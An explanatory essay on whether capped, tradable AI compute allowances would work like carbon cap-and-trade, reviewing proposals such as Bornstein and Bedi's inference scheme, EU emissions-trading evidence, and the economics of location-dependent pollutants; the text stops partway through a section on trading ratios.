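# Why AI compute differs from pollution as a tradable capped commodity

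## What would a market in capped AI compute be, and who has proposed one?

Compute is the computing work used to train or run AI systems, and the word also covers the chips that do it. A market in capped compute would copy emissions trading, in which a government fixes the total amount of a pollutant that a group of firms may release, divides that total into allowances of one unit each, and lets the firms buy and sell them. The unit would be a quantity of calculation instead of a tonne of gas. No such market exists, so the case for or against one rests on economic theory, the history of pollution markets, a few proposals, and evidence about how companies build AI.

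Trading suits a gas such as carbon dioxide because the harm depends on total emissions, not on who emits. Compute may be different because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns the single most capable system and whoever controls it. Even if the market held total compute steady, one buyer could collect enough allowances for a training run larger than any before it. Does this make trade in compute dangerous in a way that trade in carbon is not, or would an additional rule make it safe?

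### The unit, and the right to use it

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A training run produces one AI model by using data to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The size of the run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or do work.

Training and inference both take enormous amounts of compute. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) put the training of a state-of-the-art language model at close to 10²⁷ FLOP. They estimate that a single exchange of 750 tokens (word fragments), including prompt and reply, takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, handles some 2.5 billion prompts a day, which comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, a figure they round up to 10²⁷. On these figures, a year of serving the public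 takes about as much compute as one of the largest training runs, but that compute is spread across hundreds of billions of small, separate jobs rather than used in one job with one product.

A company today gets compute by buying chips or renting time on someone else's, usually priced by the GPU-hour (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that runs most AI work). Under an aggregate cap, meaning a limit on what all holders together may compute in a period, a company would also need allowances, which are rights to compute. It could not lawfully run its chips without them, just as a steelmaker in a carbon market needs allowances as well as a furnace. A company that had allowances but no chips would have to rent some. Companies could trade allowances without moving any hardware.

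Financial markets have begun to trade contracts on the price of compute. These let a company insure itself against changes in what chips cost to rent, but unlike a cap, they do not limit how much anyone computes. CME Group, the American derivatives exchange, planned to list futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200, from 5 October 2026, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, was slow to approve them. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported a complaint about the length of the review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. In September, The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that approval would not come in time for an October launch. In mid-November,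 other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were seeking approval for their own compute futures, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026).

### The steps of cap-and-trade

The regulator first decides which firms the scheme covers, usually those above a certain size, and how much they may emit together in a year. It can then auction the allowances, which raises money, or give them away. Bornstein and Bedi point out that the carbon markets of the European Union, China, California and South Korea all give out free allowances, because regulators fear that firms that had to pay for every tonne would move to places with laxer rules, a problem known as "carbon leakage".

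A regulator that gives allowances away needs a rule for how many each firm gets. Under grandfathering, a firm gets allowances for a fraction of its past emissions, so a plant that emitted 100 units in the base period might get 90. Under benchmarking, a firm gets the allowances that an efficient producer would have needed for the same output, such as the same tonnage of steel. Benchmarking is more common, and Bornstein and Bedi adopt it for AI.

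A market would also need metering. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, argues that compute is well suited to it because cloud providers already track usage to the GPU-hour. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what complete accounts might look like, though for a policy without allowances. Each company would keep a database listing the chip type, GPU-hours and purpose of every workload on its chips. Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional auditing measures, the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. This figure is a design estimate, not a trial result. An allowance scheme in FLOP would also need a table for converting GPU-hours, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one.

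At the end of the year, each firm surrenders one allowance for every unit it used, and the regulator cancels them. A firm without enough allowances pays a penalty, which has to be harsh enough that buying allowances is cheaper. A firm with allowances left over can sell them, or bank them for a later year if the rules permit.

Suppose the cap is 100 units of compute and two firms receive 50 each. One needs only 30 and the other wants 70, so the second buys 20 from the first. The total is still 100, and the regulator never had to find out which firm had the better use for the extra 20. Whether the regulator should care that one firm now has 70 is a separate question, because the cap limits only the total.

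### Total compute, run size and one holder's share

A rule on compute can limit the total amount, the size of any single training run, or the share of the total that one holder may have. People call all three "compute caps," but they are very different limits.

Under an aggregate cap of 10²⁸ FLOP a year with free trade, a buyer with enough money could legally acquire every allowance and use them all on one run of 10²⁸ FLOP. A per-run ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP with no aggregate cap would limit the size of each run, but ten thousand developers could each carry out a run of that size, and total compute could grow indefinitely. If the regulator kept the aggregate cap and barred anyone from holding more than a fifth of the allowances, the largest run one holder could carry out in a year would be 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, provided that holders did not pool their allowances or save them for later years.

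Several of the best-known proposals for restricting AI compute would limit the size of individual training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would set FLOP thresholds for training, so that no one builds an AI far beyond human ability before it is safe to do so. An older text that Andrea Miotti helped draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has as its main provision a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold. A reader who knows carbon markets would expect its title to mean a cap on the worldwide total, but any number of systems just below the threshold would comply.

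Other proposals would regulate how a company divides its compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as one option, that each company spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. In a companion post to the accounting scheme above, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a 15% limit on research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that such a limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, by a year. Percentages don't limit a company's total compute or its largest run, so a company that doubles its stock of chips could also double its capabilities research if it keeps the same proportions.

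### Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for inference

Bornstein and Bedi published the most fully specified proposal for tradable compute allowances in January 2026. They argue that AI companies compete by scale and neglect efficiency. As a result, they say, universities and small firms cannot afford to take part, since a serious competitor would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Electricity use also keeps climbing, and they estimate that OpenAI's daily queries alone consume about 850,000 kilowatt-hours.

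They are encouraged by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost while US export controls kept the best chips out of China. They reason that if severe scarcity produced that much ingenuity, a mild financial incentive should produce some everywhere. The inference is plausible but loose, because DeepSeek faced a shortage of hardware, whereas the proposed scheme would put a price on using hardware that firms already have.

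The scheme would cover companies above a certain level of FLOP use. Each year a governing body would give them "AI Allowances", which Bornstein and Bedi denominate in electrical power, with a one-megawatt allowance as their example. Companies could sell what they did not need or bank it, and would face harsh penalties for going over. The allowances would be free, because companies might otherwise relocate ("AI leakage", in their phrase). They would also be unequal, because a flat allocation would force a company with hundreds of millions of users to turn customers away. The number that a company receives is

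A = O × B × C

where O is its output, here the FLOP it uses; B is a benchmark for the power that a FLOP ought to require; and C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator can raise for a company that runs on clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules last year or behaved monopolistically. If the company's own power use per FLOP is E, its allowances let it perform F = A/E FLOP. A company that did 100 units of computing, and needs only 80% of the benchmark power for each, receives enough for 125 units. It can grow or sell the surplus. One that needs 125% of the benchmark receives enough for 80, and must buy or cut back.

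Unlike a textbook cap, where the regulator picks a total and divides it, this scheme bases each company's allocation on its own use, and the total is the sum of those allocations. The formula does not guarantee that the total number of FLOP will fall, although Bornstein and Bedi expect it to fall with the benchmark each year as companies become more efficient. Combining the two equations gives F = O × C × B/E. If the whole industry halves its power per FLOP and the regulator halves the benchmark to match, B/E is unchanged, and so is the amount of computing the allowances permit. The total shrinks only if the regulator lowers the benchmark faster than the industry improves, or cuts the assistance factors.

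Their mathematical result concerns a single company choosing how much to compute. Let x be the FLOP it uses for inference in a year. More FLOP give better answers, with diminishing returns, so they write the model's error as x^(−k), where k is a positive number that sets how fast the error falls. Each FLOP costs a in electricity, cooling and the like. Without any scheme the company maximises

u = −x^(−k) − ax

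and the best choice, which comes from setting the derivative to zero, is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now add allowances for F FLOP and a market in which a FLOP's worth of allowances changes hands at a price b. Let y be the amount the company sells, with a negative y for a purchase. It maximises

u = −x^(−k) − ax + by, subject to x + y ≤ F.

An unused allowance is worth b, so the company sells every allowance it doesn't use, and y = F − x. With this substitution, each FLOP costs the company a for electricity and b for the allowance it could have sold. The best choice becomes x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller than before for any positive b. This is the basis for their claim that a company under cap-and-trade "provably" uses less compute.

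With k = 1 and a = 0.01, for instance, the company uses 10 units when there is no scheme. An allowance price of 0.01 reduces this to about 7.1. If the company received allowances for 10 units, it sells 2.9 of them and is better off than it was without the scheme. It breaks even with an allocation of about 8.3 units and loses with any less. Bornstein and Bedi's own plots show the same pattern, with gains for companies whose allocation is large enough.

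The proof is sound, but it shows less than it may seem to. The allocation, F, does not appear in the formula for x, so its size determines only whether the company gains or loses money. Only the price b reduces compute, and a tax of b on every FLOP would produce the same cut. Bornstein and Bedi assume that b is positive, but in a real market it is positive only if allowances are scarce, and regulators can issue too many. Christoph recounts that this happened in the early years of the EU's carbon market, when the price crashed and did not recover until regulators tightened the cap.

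Another difficulty is that the proof covers one year and holds F fixed, whereas under the allocation formula, A = O × B × C, the FLOP a company uses now increase the allowances it receives later. A company exactly at the benchmark would get back about as many allowances over the following years as it surrendered, so it would have little reason to compute less. It would still have a reason to use less power per FLOP. That is good enough for Bornstein and Bedi, who want efficiency, but not for anyone who wants a firm limit on the total.

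Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they fear that a blanket cap covering development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They add that companies such as OpenAI earn most of their revenue from inference, so a market in inference allowances could bring in money for smaller and more efficient rivals. They also cite research that attributes an outsized share of AI's emissions to inference. The exemption also weakens an objection they discuss at some length, that slowing AI development could endanger the national security of the country that does it.

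The cap applies only to inference "for consumer use", so a company could move its chips from serving customers to training, or to running its own models on its own research, without surrendering any allowances. In a sample disclosure that Larsen and Dean drew up to illustrate their accounts, serving customers takes 19% of a company's compute and research on more capable models takes 64%. Such a company would need allowances for less than a fifth of its compute.

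Bornstein and Bedi would not count any of this as a failure, because their scheme is about energy and competition, not catastrophic risk. They do worry that if a few firms reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), nobody will be able to check them. They expect wider access to help with that, but only as a side benefit.

### Consumer chips in Plan A

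The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and released on 9 July 2026, makes a suggestion with a very different purpose. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Its main controls are on specialised AI chips, and governments would register and inspect the factories, buyers and data centres.

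Those controls would not cover phones and laptops. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why. Ordinary chips are poor substitutes for AI chips because linking many of them wastes most of their computing power. Even with proper AI chips, the largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. The post cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. A government might conceivably commandeer that many, but it could not do so in secret.

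That protection weakens as devices multiply. If the world's stock of phones and computers doubled, the same number of machines would make up only 2.5 to 5% of it, making a covert project easier to hide. So under the plan, Astral Codex Ten reports, if consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might need to introduce cap-and-trade, have chipmakers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or do both, capping only the old designs. At current growth rates, production would not reach that level until the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could bring that forward.

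The blog gives no allocation rule and does not say who would hold the allowances. It describes the effect on the public as a tax on devices, probably a brief one, since manufacturers would have good reason to switch to chips outside the cap. The cap would limit the supply of hardware, not its use, so a chip, once sold, could run day and night without using up any further allowance. For the largest training runs, the plan relies instead on a common ceiling that applies to every company.

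The proposals therefore face quite different objections. One objection to trading is that a rich developer could buy enough allowances for a record-breaking training run. This does not apply to Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, in which training needs no allowance and anyone with the chips could carry out such a run. In the consumer-chip market, the concern would be that a buyer could quietly gather millions of devices, but a cap on production makes that harder whichever manufacturer holds the allowances. The objection applies fully to a tradable cap on training compute itself. Christoph proposes such a cap for high-stakes runs, with an allowance requirement that rises or falls with the risk that independent evaluators find. Under that proposal, a developer could use each allowance it buys to train on a larger scale.

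## Why does it not matter who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide?

A firm that buys carbon allowances uses them to operate on a larger scale than its initial share allowed, as a developer could under Christoph's proposal. This is harmless in a carbon market because the seller must emit that much less, and the climate responds only to total emissions.

### One atmosphere, one total

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough for winds to spread it everywhere. Gas from a chimney in Poland travels around the northern hemisphere within weeks or months and reaches the southern hemisphere in about a year, and a good part of it remains for centuries. The air beside a power station holds slightly more carbon dioxide than the air over the open ocean, but breathing the extra amount does not hurt anyone. The gas does damage through warming, which depends on the total amount in the atmosphere.

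Economists call carbon dioxide a uniformly mixed pollutant, meaning that its harm depends only on total emissions, wherever they occur. The label does not cover other pollutants that a chimney that emits carbon dioxide may also release, such as soot, whose harm depends on who lives nearby.

In symbols, if n firms emit e₁, e₂ and so on up to eₙ, the damage is

D(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ).

When the first firm sells ten allowances to the second, e₁ falls by ten and e₂ rises by ten. The total stays the same, so the damage does too. This holds whatever the shape of D. Damage may well rise faster as emissions grow, so that an extra tonne does more harm when the total is higher, but at any given total it does the same harm whichever firm emits it. A regulator that has fixed the total can therefore ignore who trades with whom.

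### Why the cheaper plant cuts more

Suppose two plants must each cut their emissions by 100 tonnes. Plant A can cut a tonne for $20, and plant B can do it for $80. If each plant makes its own cuts, A spends $2,000 and B spends $8,000, for a total of $10,000. If A cuts all 200 tonnes, the total cost is $4,000 and total emissions are the same.

Tradable allowances give the plants a reason to arrange this themselves. B would pay up to $80 for an allowance that spares it a tonne of cuts, and A would accept anything above $20. At a price of $50, B buys 100 allowances for $5,000 and saves $3,000. A spends $4,000 on cuts and receives $5,000, so it gains $1,000 instead of losing $2,000.

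Real plants rarely face a constant cost per tonne. The first cuts may need only better maintenance, while later ones need new equipment. The cost of cutting one more tonne is called the marginal abatement cost. Suppose it rises steadily at both plants, by 20 cents with each tonne at A and 80 cents at B, so that the hundredth tonne still costs $20 at A and $80 at B. Having A make all the cuts would now be wasteful, since its last tonne would cost $40 while B's first would cost less than a dollar. The cheapest way to cut 200 tonnes is to cut 160 at A and 40 at B, where the last tonne costs $32 at both plants. This costs $3,200 in total, compared with $5,000 if each plant cuts 100.

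A market finds that split without anyone calculating it. Suppose firm i would emit uᵢ tonnes if nobody limited it. It cuts aᵢ tonnes at a cost of Cᵢ(aᵢ), starts with wᵢ allowances, and can buy or sell at a price p. Its net cost is

Cᵢ(aᵢ) + p(uᵢ − aᵢ − wᵢ).

The firm does best by cutting emissions until its marginal abatement cost equals the price, Cᵢ′(aᵢ) = p. All firms face the same price, so their marginal costs end up equal, as they must be for total cost to be lowest. If one firm's last tonne of cuts cost $60 and another could cut one more tonne for $30, shifting a tonne of cuts to the second firm would save $30 without changing total emissions. A regulator could in principle order the same cuts directly, but it would need to know every firm's costs, whereas under trading each firm needs to know only its own.

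None of this shows that the cap is at the right level.

### From Dales and Crocker to Montgomery's proof

Leaving the level of the cap to others was a deliberate choice. In the 1960s, economists who wrote about pollution mostly wanted to tax it at a rate equal to the harm done by one more unit, an idea that goes back to the British economist A. C. Pigou. Lawmakers preferred direct controls such as emission standards. Berta (2020), in *Efficiency without Optimality*, traces tradable allowances to dissatisfaction with both. Economists thought standards were needlessly costly, but setting the ideal tax required putting a money value on the damage, which nobody knew how to do well. In 1960 Ronald Coase had suggested that polluters and their victims could bargain, but that is hardly practical when pollution affects a whole city.

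In 1968 the Canadian economist John Dales proposed that the government set the total amount of pollution and let a market in pollution rights find the price. He regarded the choice of total as political and wrote that "economists cannot be of any significant help in making this decision". Berta points out that leaving this choice to the state makes Dales less of a free-marketeer than his reputation suggests.

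Thomas Crocker had sketched a similar market in 1966. In *On Air Pollution Control Instruments* (1972), he argued that an agency would need an enormous and constant flow of information to find the ideal tax or standard. If harm rises unevenly with concentration, a change at one factory alters how much harm each of the others does, and the agency must recalculate. He also distrusted standards because agencies negotiate them with a small number of large emitters, and he expected the two sides to collude. He proposed instead that the agency define emission "rights" and sell them by competitive bidding.

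The formal proof came from Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. He began with a result of Kenneth Arrow's, that markets could in theory deal with pollution if there were a separate good for every combination of polluter, victim and type of harm. Arrow himself was pessimistic about it, because each of those markets would have one buyer and one seller, and nothing would force them to a competitive price. With a uniformly mixed pollutant the difficulty disappears. A tonne from any polluter affects a given victim in the same way, so a single good, the right to emit a tonne, can replace all those combinations and attract many buyers and sellers. Montgomery proved that a competitive market in such rights meets the cap at the lowest total cost. (He also analysed a second kind of allowance, for pollution whose harm depends on location.)

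### Who receives the allowances first

In Montgomery's market, final emissions are the same however the regulator first hands out the allowances. As in Bornstein and Bedi's model of a single company, the first allocation is worth a fixed sum of money, here p × wᵢ, so it does not change how many tonnes are profitable to cut.

Suppose the same two plants with rising costs would each emit 300 tonnes without a limit, and that the cap is 400 tonnes. Each plant represents many like it, so nobody can move the price from $32.

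| First allocation | A emits | B emits | A's net cost | B's net cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 each | 140 | 260 | $640 | $2,560 | $3,200 |
| All 400 to A | 140 | 260 | −$5,760 | $8,960 | $3,200 |
| All 400 to B | 140 | 260 | $7,040 | −$3,840 | $3,200 |

The allocation shifts thousands of dollars between the plants but doesn't change how much either one emits. Hahn and Stavins, in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. They stress its political value because a legislature can give allowances to whichever interests it needs to win over without weakening the scheme or raising its total cost.

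They also identify ways it can fail. Trading may cost money. With a $5 fee per tonne on each side of a deal, plant A emits 150 tonnes and plant B emits 250 if they start with 200 allowances each, but A emits 130 and B emits 270 if B starts with all 400. Firms may not minimise costs, for instance if managers treat free allowances as a target to meet and never think of selling them. A large trader may have market power. A firm's allocation may also depend on what it does. If each tonne emitted this year earned half an allowance next year, emitting would cost a firm only about half the market price, and it would cut less. Bornstein and Bedi's allocation formula has this last flaw.

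Europe provided a good test in 2013, when power producers in most EU countries lost most of their free allowances while those in eight countries kept a significant share. Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, compared the two groups from 2009 to 2017. Producers that lost their free allowances bought more allowances and did not change their emissions significantly. Small emitters showed signs of behaving differently, perhaps because trading was relatively costly for them, but they emit too little to affect the result for the sector.

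Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, reproduced the main finding and mostly failed to confirm the exception for small emitters. However, in one check, changing the definition of which firms had lost their allowances reversed the sign of the estimated effects in most versions.

Bogachev and Venmans (2026), in *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions*, argue, by contrast, that free allocation does matter in practice. They cite a study by De Jonghe, Mulier and Schepens, which found that in the years after a sudden price rise, 2017 to 2019, firms with few free allowances cut their emissions by 7% more than firms with many. This evidence covers more than power stations, but it is weaker than Zaklan's because, under benchmarking, firms whose free allowances cover little of their emissions are often dirty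 ones, which may have more cheap cuts left to make. The independence property seems a fair approximation for large, experienced traders, but a less reliable one for everyone else.

### What the European scheme has achieved

The EU Emissions Trading System, the world's first carbon market, has run since 2005 and covers over 10,000 installations. Covered emissions fell by 2% in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026), and are now about half their 2005 level. The cap for 2030 is 62% below that level.

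The EU's cap can hold emissions down even when they are below it, because firms may bank allowances and the cap shrinks each year. A spare allowance is therefore valuable if its owner expects a shortage later. Emissions are below the cap, according to EUbusiness' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell 1.6 pct in 2025* (2026), and the surplus in 2025 was about 1.02 billion allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*. That is roughly a year's emissions. Yet auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, and firms would not have paid that for allowances they expected to remain plentiful.

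Allowances were worth far less in the trial phase, from 2005 to 2007. Bogachev and Venmans trace the price crash to caps that regulators set without verified emissions data, and to a rule that stopped firms from carrying spare allowances into the next phase. Governments can also loosen a cap. Dwyer (2026) reported in *Q&A* that in July 2026 the Commission proposed that covered emissions should fall more slowly from 2031.

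The scheme caused only part of the halving, and it is harder to establish how much. The Commission credited it with all of the fall in a release printed in Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026), but European industry has also shifted towards services and higher-value goods, high fuel prices have encouraged efficiency, and some plants closed during the financial crisis. More wind and solar power and a move from coal to gas also contributed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU power, industry emissions fall as carbon trading system expands*, although the carbon price gives power companies a reason to drop coal.

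The scheme covers only installations above a certain capacity. To isolate its effect, Bogachev and Venmans matched covered plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom with uncovered plants in the same country that had similar emissions, then compared how emissions changed in the two groups after 2003–2007. The scheme lowered emissions by about 12% in 2008–2012, 18% in 2013–2020 and 41% in 2021–2023. The average reduction over the whole period is between 14% and 22%, depending on how they allow for shocks to particular sectors and countries.

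These percentages compare emissions with what they would have been without the scheme, so they are not shares of the 50% fall. If emissions are at 50% of their 2005 level and the scheme has cut them by 41%, they would be at about 85% without it. The scheme would then account for roughly 35 of the 50 percentage points, and other causes for 15. If we use the long-run average cut of 14% to 22% instead, the scheme accounts for only 8 to 14 points, though that probably understates its present effect, which has grown.

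Even the 41% is uncertain. The standard error implies a range from about 21% to 57%, and the sample leans towards small industrial plants, whereas electricity contributed most to the overall fall. Bogachev and Venmans, who were funded by Carbon Cap Management, an investment firm specialising in carbon markets, regard their estimates as a lower bound. They give one good reason, which is that after about 2015 the uncovered plants increasingly faced climate policies of their own, so the covered plants were not being compared with unregulated ones. They also found larger cuts at the largest plants.

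Other methods give figures of the same order. Bogachev and Venmans report that Bayer and Aklin, using sectors outside the scheme as a comparison, found an average reduction of 10% up to 2016. Biancalani and colleagues, using industry in seven countries outside Europe, found 15.4% on average and about 35% by 2020. Beyond Europe, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt pooled evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes in a doctoral thesis and found that at least 17 had cut emissions, by between 5% and 21%. So a cap with trading can reduce emissions substantially, but Europe's took well over a decade to have a large effect.

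### The assumptions, applied to compute

The case for letting anyone buy carbon allowances relies on four assumptions: harm depends only on total emissions, units are interchangeable, no trader can move the price, and the regulator can measure what each firm emits. Carbon markets satisfy these assumptions well enough, but a market in compute might not.

The first is the most doubtful. Christoph, who favours such a market, concedes that "Compute is not harm". If the danger comes from the largest training run, damage is closer to D(max(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)), where each e is now the size of one developer's run. If a developer then buys other firms' allowances for one huge run, the damage rises even though the sum stays the same.

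A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same gas in every country and every year, but FLOP are not clearly interchangeable. A FLOP on a phone is of little use for training a frontier model, and as training methods improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model. The assumption that no single company can influence the price of allowances is also weaker for compute, since a few companies do most frontier training and one of them could be large enough to do so.

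Compute does best on measurement, but a carbon regulator still has the easier job because it needs only each firm's total emissions. If the size of individual runs matters, a compute regulator must also know how many FLOP went into each model, and Christoph warns that developers might split their workloads to stay below a threshold.

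## What goes wrong when harm depends on where pollution is emitted?

Regulators of smoke and sulphur face a similar problem, because they cannot tell how much harm a firm does from its total emissions alone. Sulphur dioxide from a power station in rural Oregon drifts over few people, while the same amount released just upwind of New York reaches millions. Economists call sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot non-uniformly mixed pollutants, meaning that their harm depends on where firms emit them as well as how much. When firms trade allowances for these pollutants one for one, the damage can rise even though total emissions stay fixed.

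### Transfer coefficients

To predict what a trade will do, a regulator has to know how each source affects the air in each place that matters. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, describe a region with m sources and n "receptor points", which are the places where the regulator wants to limit the concentration of a pollutant. The transfer coefficient dᵢⱼ is the amount that one unit of emissions from source i adds to the concentration at receptor j. The concentration there is the sum over all the sources:

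qⱼ = d₁ⱼe₁ + d₂ⱼe₂ + … + dₘⱼeₘ

The regulator sets a standard qⱼ* for each receptor, perhaps a stricter one in crowded districts. The goal is the cheapest set of emissions that keeps every qⱼ at or below its standard. With a uniformly mixed pollutant, all the coefficients are equal, so only total emissions matter.

The coefficients come from models of how air carries pollution. They depend on the weather, the height and width of the chimney, and the temperature and speed of the gas leaving it. Two neighbouring plants can have quite different coefficients if one has a taller chimney.

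Suppose a tonne emitted by plant B adds 5 units to the concentration in a certain town, and a tonne from plant A, which is farther away, adds 1. If B buys ten allowances from A and uses them, total emissions do not change, but B's extra emissions add 50 units to the town's air and A's cut removes only 10. If the town was already at its limit, the trade creates a hot spot, a place where trading lets pollution reach a harmful concentration.

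### Montgomery's allowance for every receptor

Montgomery's 1972 paper proposed a way to keep trading and prevent hot spots. The regulator issues rights to raise the concentration at a particular receptor, now called ambient allowances, instead of rights to emit a tonne. It issues qⱼ* allowances for receptor j, and a source that emits eᵢ tonnes must hold dᵢⱼeᵢ of them. In the example, B would need five town allowances for every tonne and A would need one. If B's smoke also reached a lake, B would need lake allowances too.

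Each receptor has its own market and its own price, pⱼ. Instead of matching its marginal abatement cost to a single price, firm i now cuts until

Cᵢ′(aᵢ) = p₁dᵢ₁ + p₂dᵢ₂ + … + pₙdᵢₙ.

If a town allowance costs $10 and no other receptor matters, emitting a tonne costs B $50 and A $10, so B cuts its emissions more. Montgomery proved that such competitive trading meets every standard at the lowest total cost, regardless of who receives the allowances initially. The regulator needs to know the coefficients but not any firm's costs.

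The burden falls on the firms instead. Each must assemble what Krupnick and colleagues call a "portfolio" of allowances, with one kind for every receptor its smoke reaches. Fifty receptors require fifty markets, which brings back part of the difficulty Arrow saw, that of too many separate goods. A firm may have to buy in some markets while it sells in others. If new equipment changes how gas leaves a chimney, the coefficients must be recalculated. Krupnick and colleagues thought brokers might make all this easier, but still expected the cost of trading to be substantial. Tietenberg (1995) surveyed two decades of work on the subject in *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters* and similarly found the design fairly simple but complicated to put into practice.

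### What it costs to ignore location

A regulator could instead issue one kind of allowance for the whole region, let sources trade it tonne for tonne, and set the total low enough that even the worst receptor meets its standard. This keeps the market simple, but Tietenberg found that the extra cost varied enormously across eight simulation studies of American cities and regions. Each study compared the cost of simple emission trading with that of the cheapest way to meet the same air standards, and also covered conventional rules, which tell each source what to do. These are some of the results.

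| Area and pollutant | Simple trading, relative to least cost | Conventional rules, relative to simple trading |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, sulphates | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Baltimore, particulates | 1.88 | 2.50 |
| Lower Delaware Valley, sulphur dioxide | 2.13 | 0.83 |
| Four Corners region, sulphur dioxide | 2.50 | 1.70 |
| Baltimore, nitrogen dioxide | 8.64 | 0.69 |
| Chicago, nitrogen dioxide | 33.9 | 0.42 |

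Ignoring location would have added 7% to the least possible cost in Los Angeles and multiplied it by almost 34 in Chicago. A figure below 1 in the last column means that conventional rules would have cost less than trading. In Chicago, those rules would still have cost about 14 times the minimum.

The main reason for the high figures is that large sources sometimes cluster around the most polluted receptor. For example, suppose one of ten identical plants is beside the receptor and the other nine are so far away that their smoke never reaches it. At each plant, the cost of cutting one more tonne rises by $1 with every tonne cut. The nearby plant has to cut 60 tonnes to meet the standard, which it will do only if an allowance costs $60. But the nine distant plants face the same price, so they each cut 60 tonnes too. The cuts cost $18,000 in total, and the $16,200 spent at the distant plants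 does not improve the air at the receptor.

Fewer of the cuts are wasted in this way when sources are more evenly spread. A stricter standard can increase the waste. In the St Louis study, tightening the particulate limit from 60 to 40 micrograms per cubic metre raised the ratio from 1.67 to 4.51.

All of these figures come from simulations that assume the regulator knows exactly how many allowances to issue. A real regulator would be unsure who would end up holding them and would probably issue fewer to be safe, which would raise the cost further. On the other hand, the studies leave out the new methods of control that a price on pollution encourages, and Tietenberg thought these might matter most in the long run.

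A regulator without a safety margin would risk hot spots instead. Tietenberg describes his earlier work with Scott Atkinson, in which emission trades pushed pollution over the legal limit in places where conventional rules would have kept it within the limit. The risk also grows over time, because a simple allowance doesn't discourage a new plant from opening beside the most polluted receptor.

### Zones and offsets

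As a compromise, the regulator can divide the region into zones and let firms trade one for one within a zone but not across its border. If the sources in a zone have similar coefficients, trades among them have little effect on air quality anywhere. The Four Corners study found that treating that whole region, which spans parts of four south-western states, as a single zone cost three to four times as much as giving each airshed its own zone. A study of Baltimore found that it took three to six zones to halve the extra cost of ignoring location.

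But the regulator has to decide how many allowances each zone receives, and to do this well it needs to know every firm's costs as well as the coefficients. Krupnick and colleagues observe that a regulator who knew all this would hardly need a market, because it could calculate the best emissions for each plant and order them directly. Simpler methods, such as cutting every zone by the same percentage, performed badly in the simulations that Tietenberg reviewed. Smaller zones also have fewer traders and do not always prevent hot spots, because chimneys of different heights in the same zone send their smoke to different places.

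Krupnick and colleagues prefer a system they call pollution offsets. Firms hold ordinary emission allowances but may trade them only if every receptor stays within its standard. If the town in the example is at its limit, B must pay A to cut five tonnes for each extra tonne B emits. When several receptors matter, the one closest to its limit usually determines how many tonnes the seller must cut.

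Montgomery had considered a similar rule, but his would have blocked any trade that worsened the air at any receptor, even one where the air was far cleaner than the law required. Krupnick and colleagues show that this is stricter than necessary and can stop firms from reaching the cheapest outcome. Under their looser rule, the cheapest outcome is a possible market equilibrium however permits are first allocated.

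The looser rule lets clean places become dirtier, up to the standard. Tietenberg reports that, for particulates in Baltimore, a version that also protected existing air quality would cost 70% more than the plain offset rule, but less than half as much as conventional regulation.

With offsets, firms don't need a portfolio of allowances, but somebody has to model the effect of each trade. In an early programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required this modelling for trades between distant sources, and it could cost more than the trade would save. Many firms traded only with close neighbours, or between chimneys at the same plant.

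### Trading ratios

A trading ratio is the number of one source's allowances needed to cover one unit of pollution from another source. The regulator sets it in advance by modelling the relative harm of pollution from the two sources.

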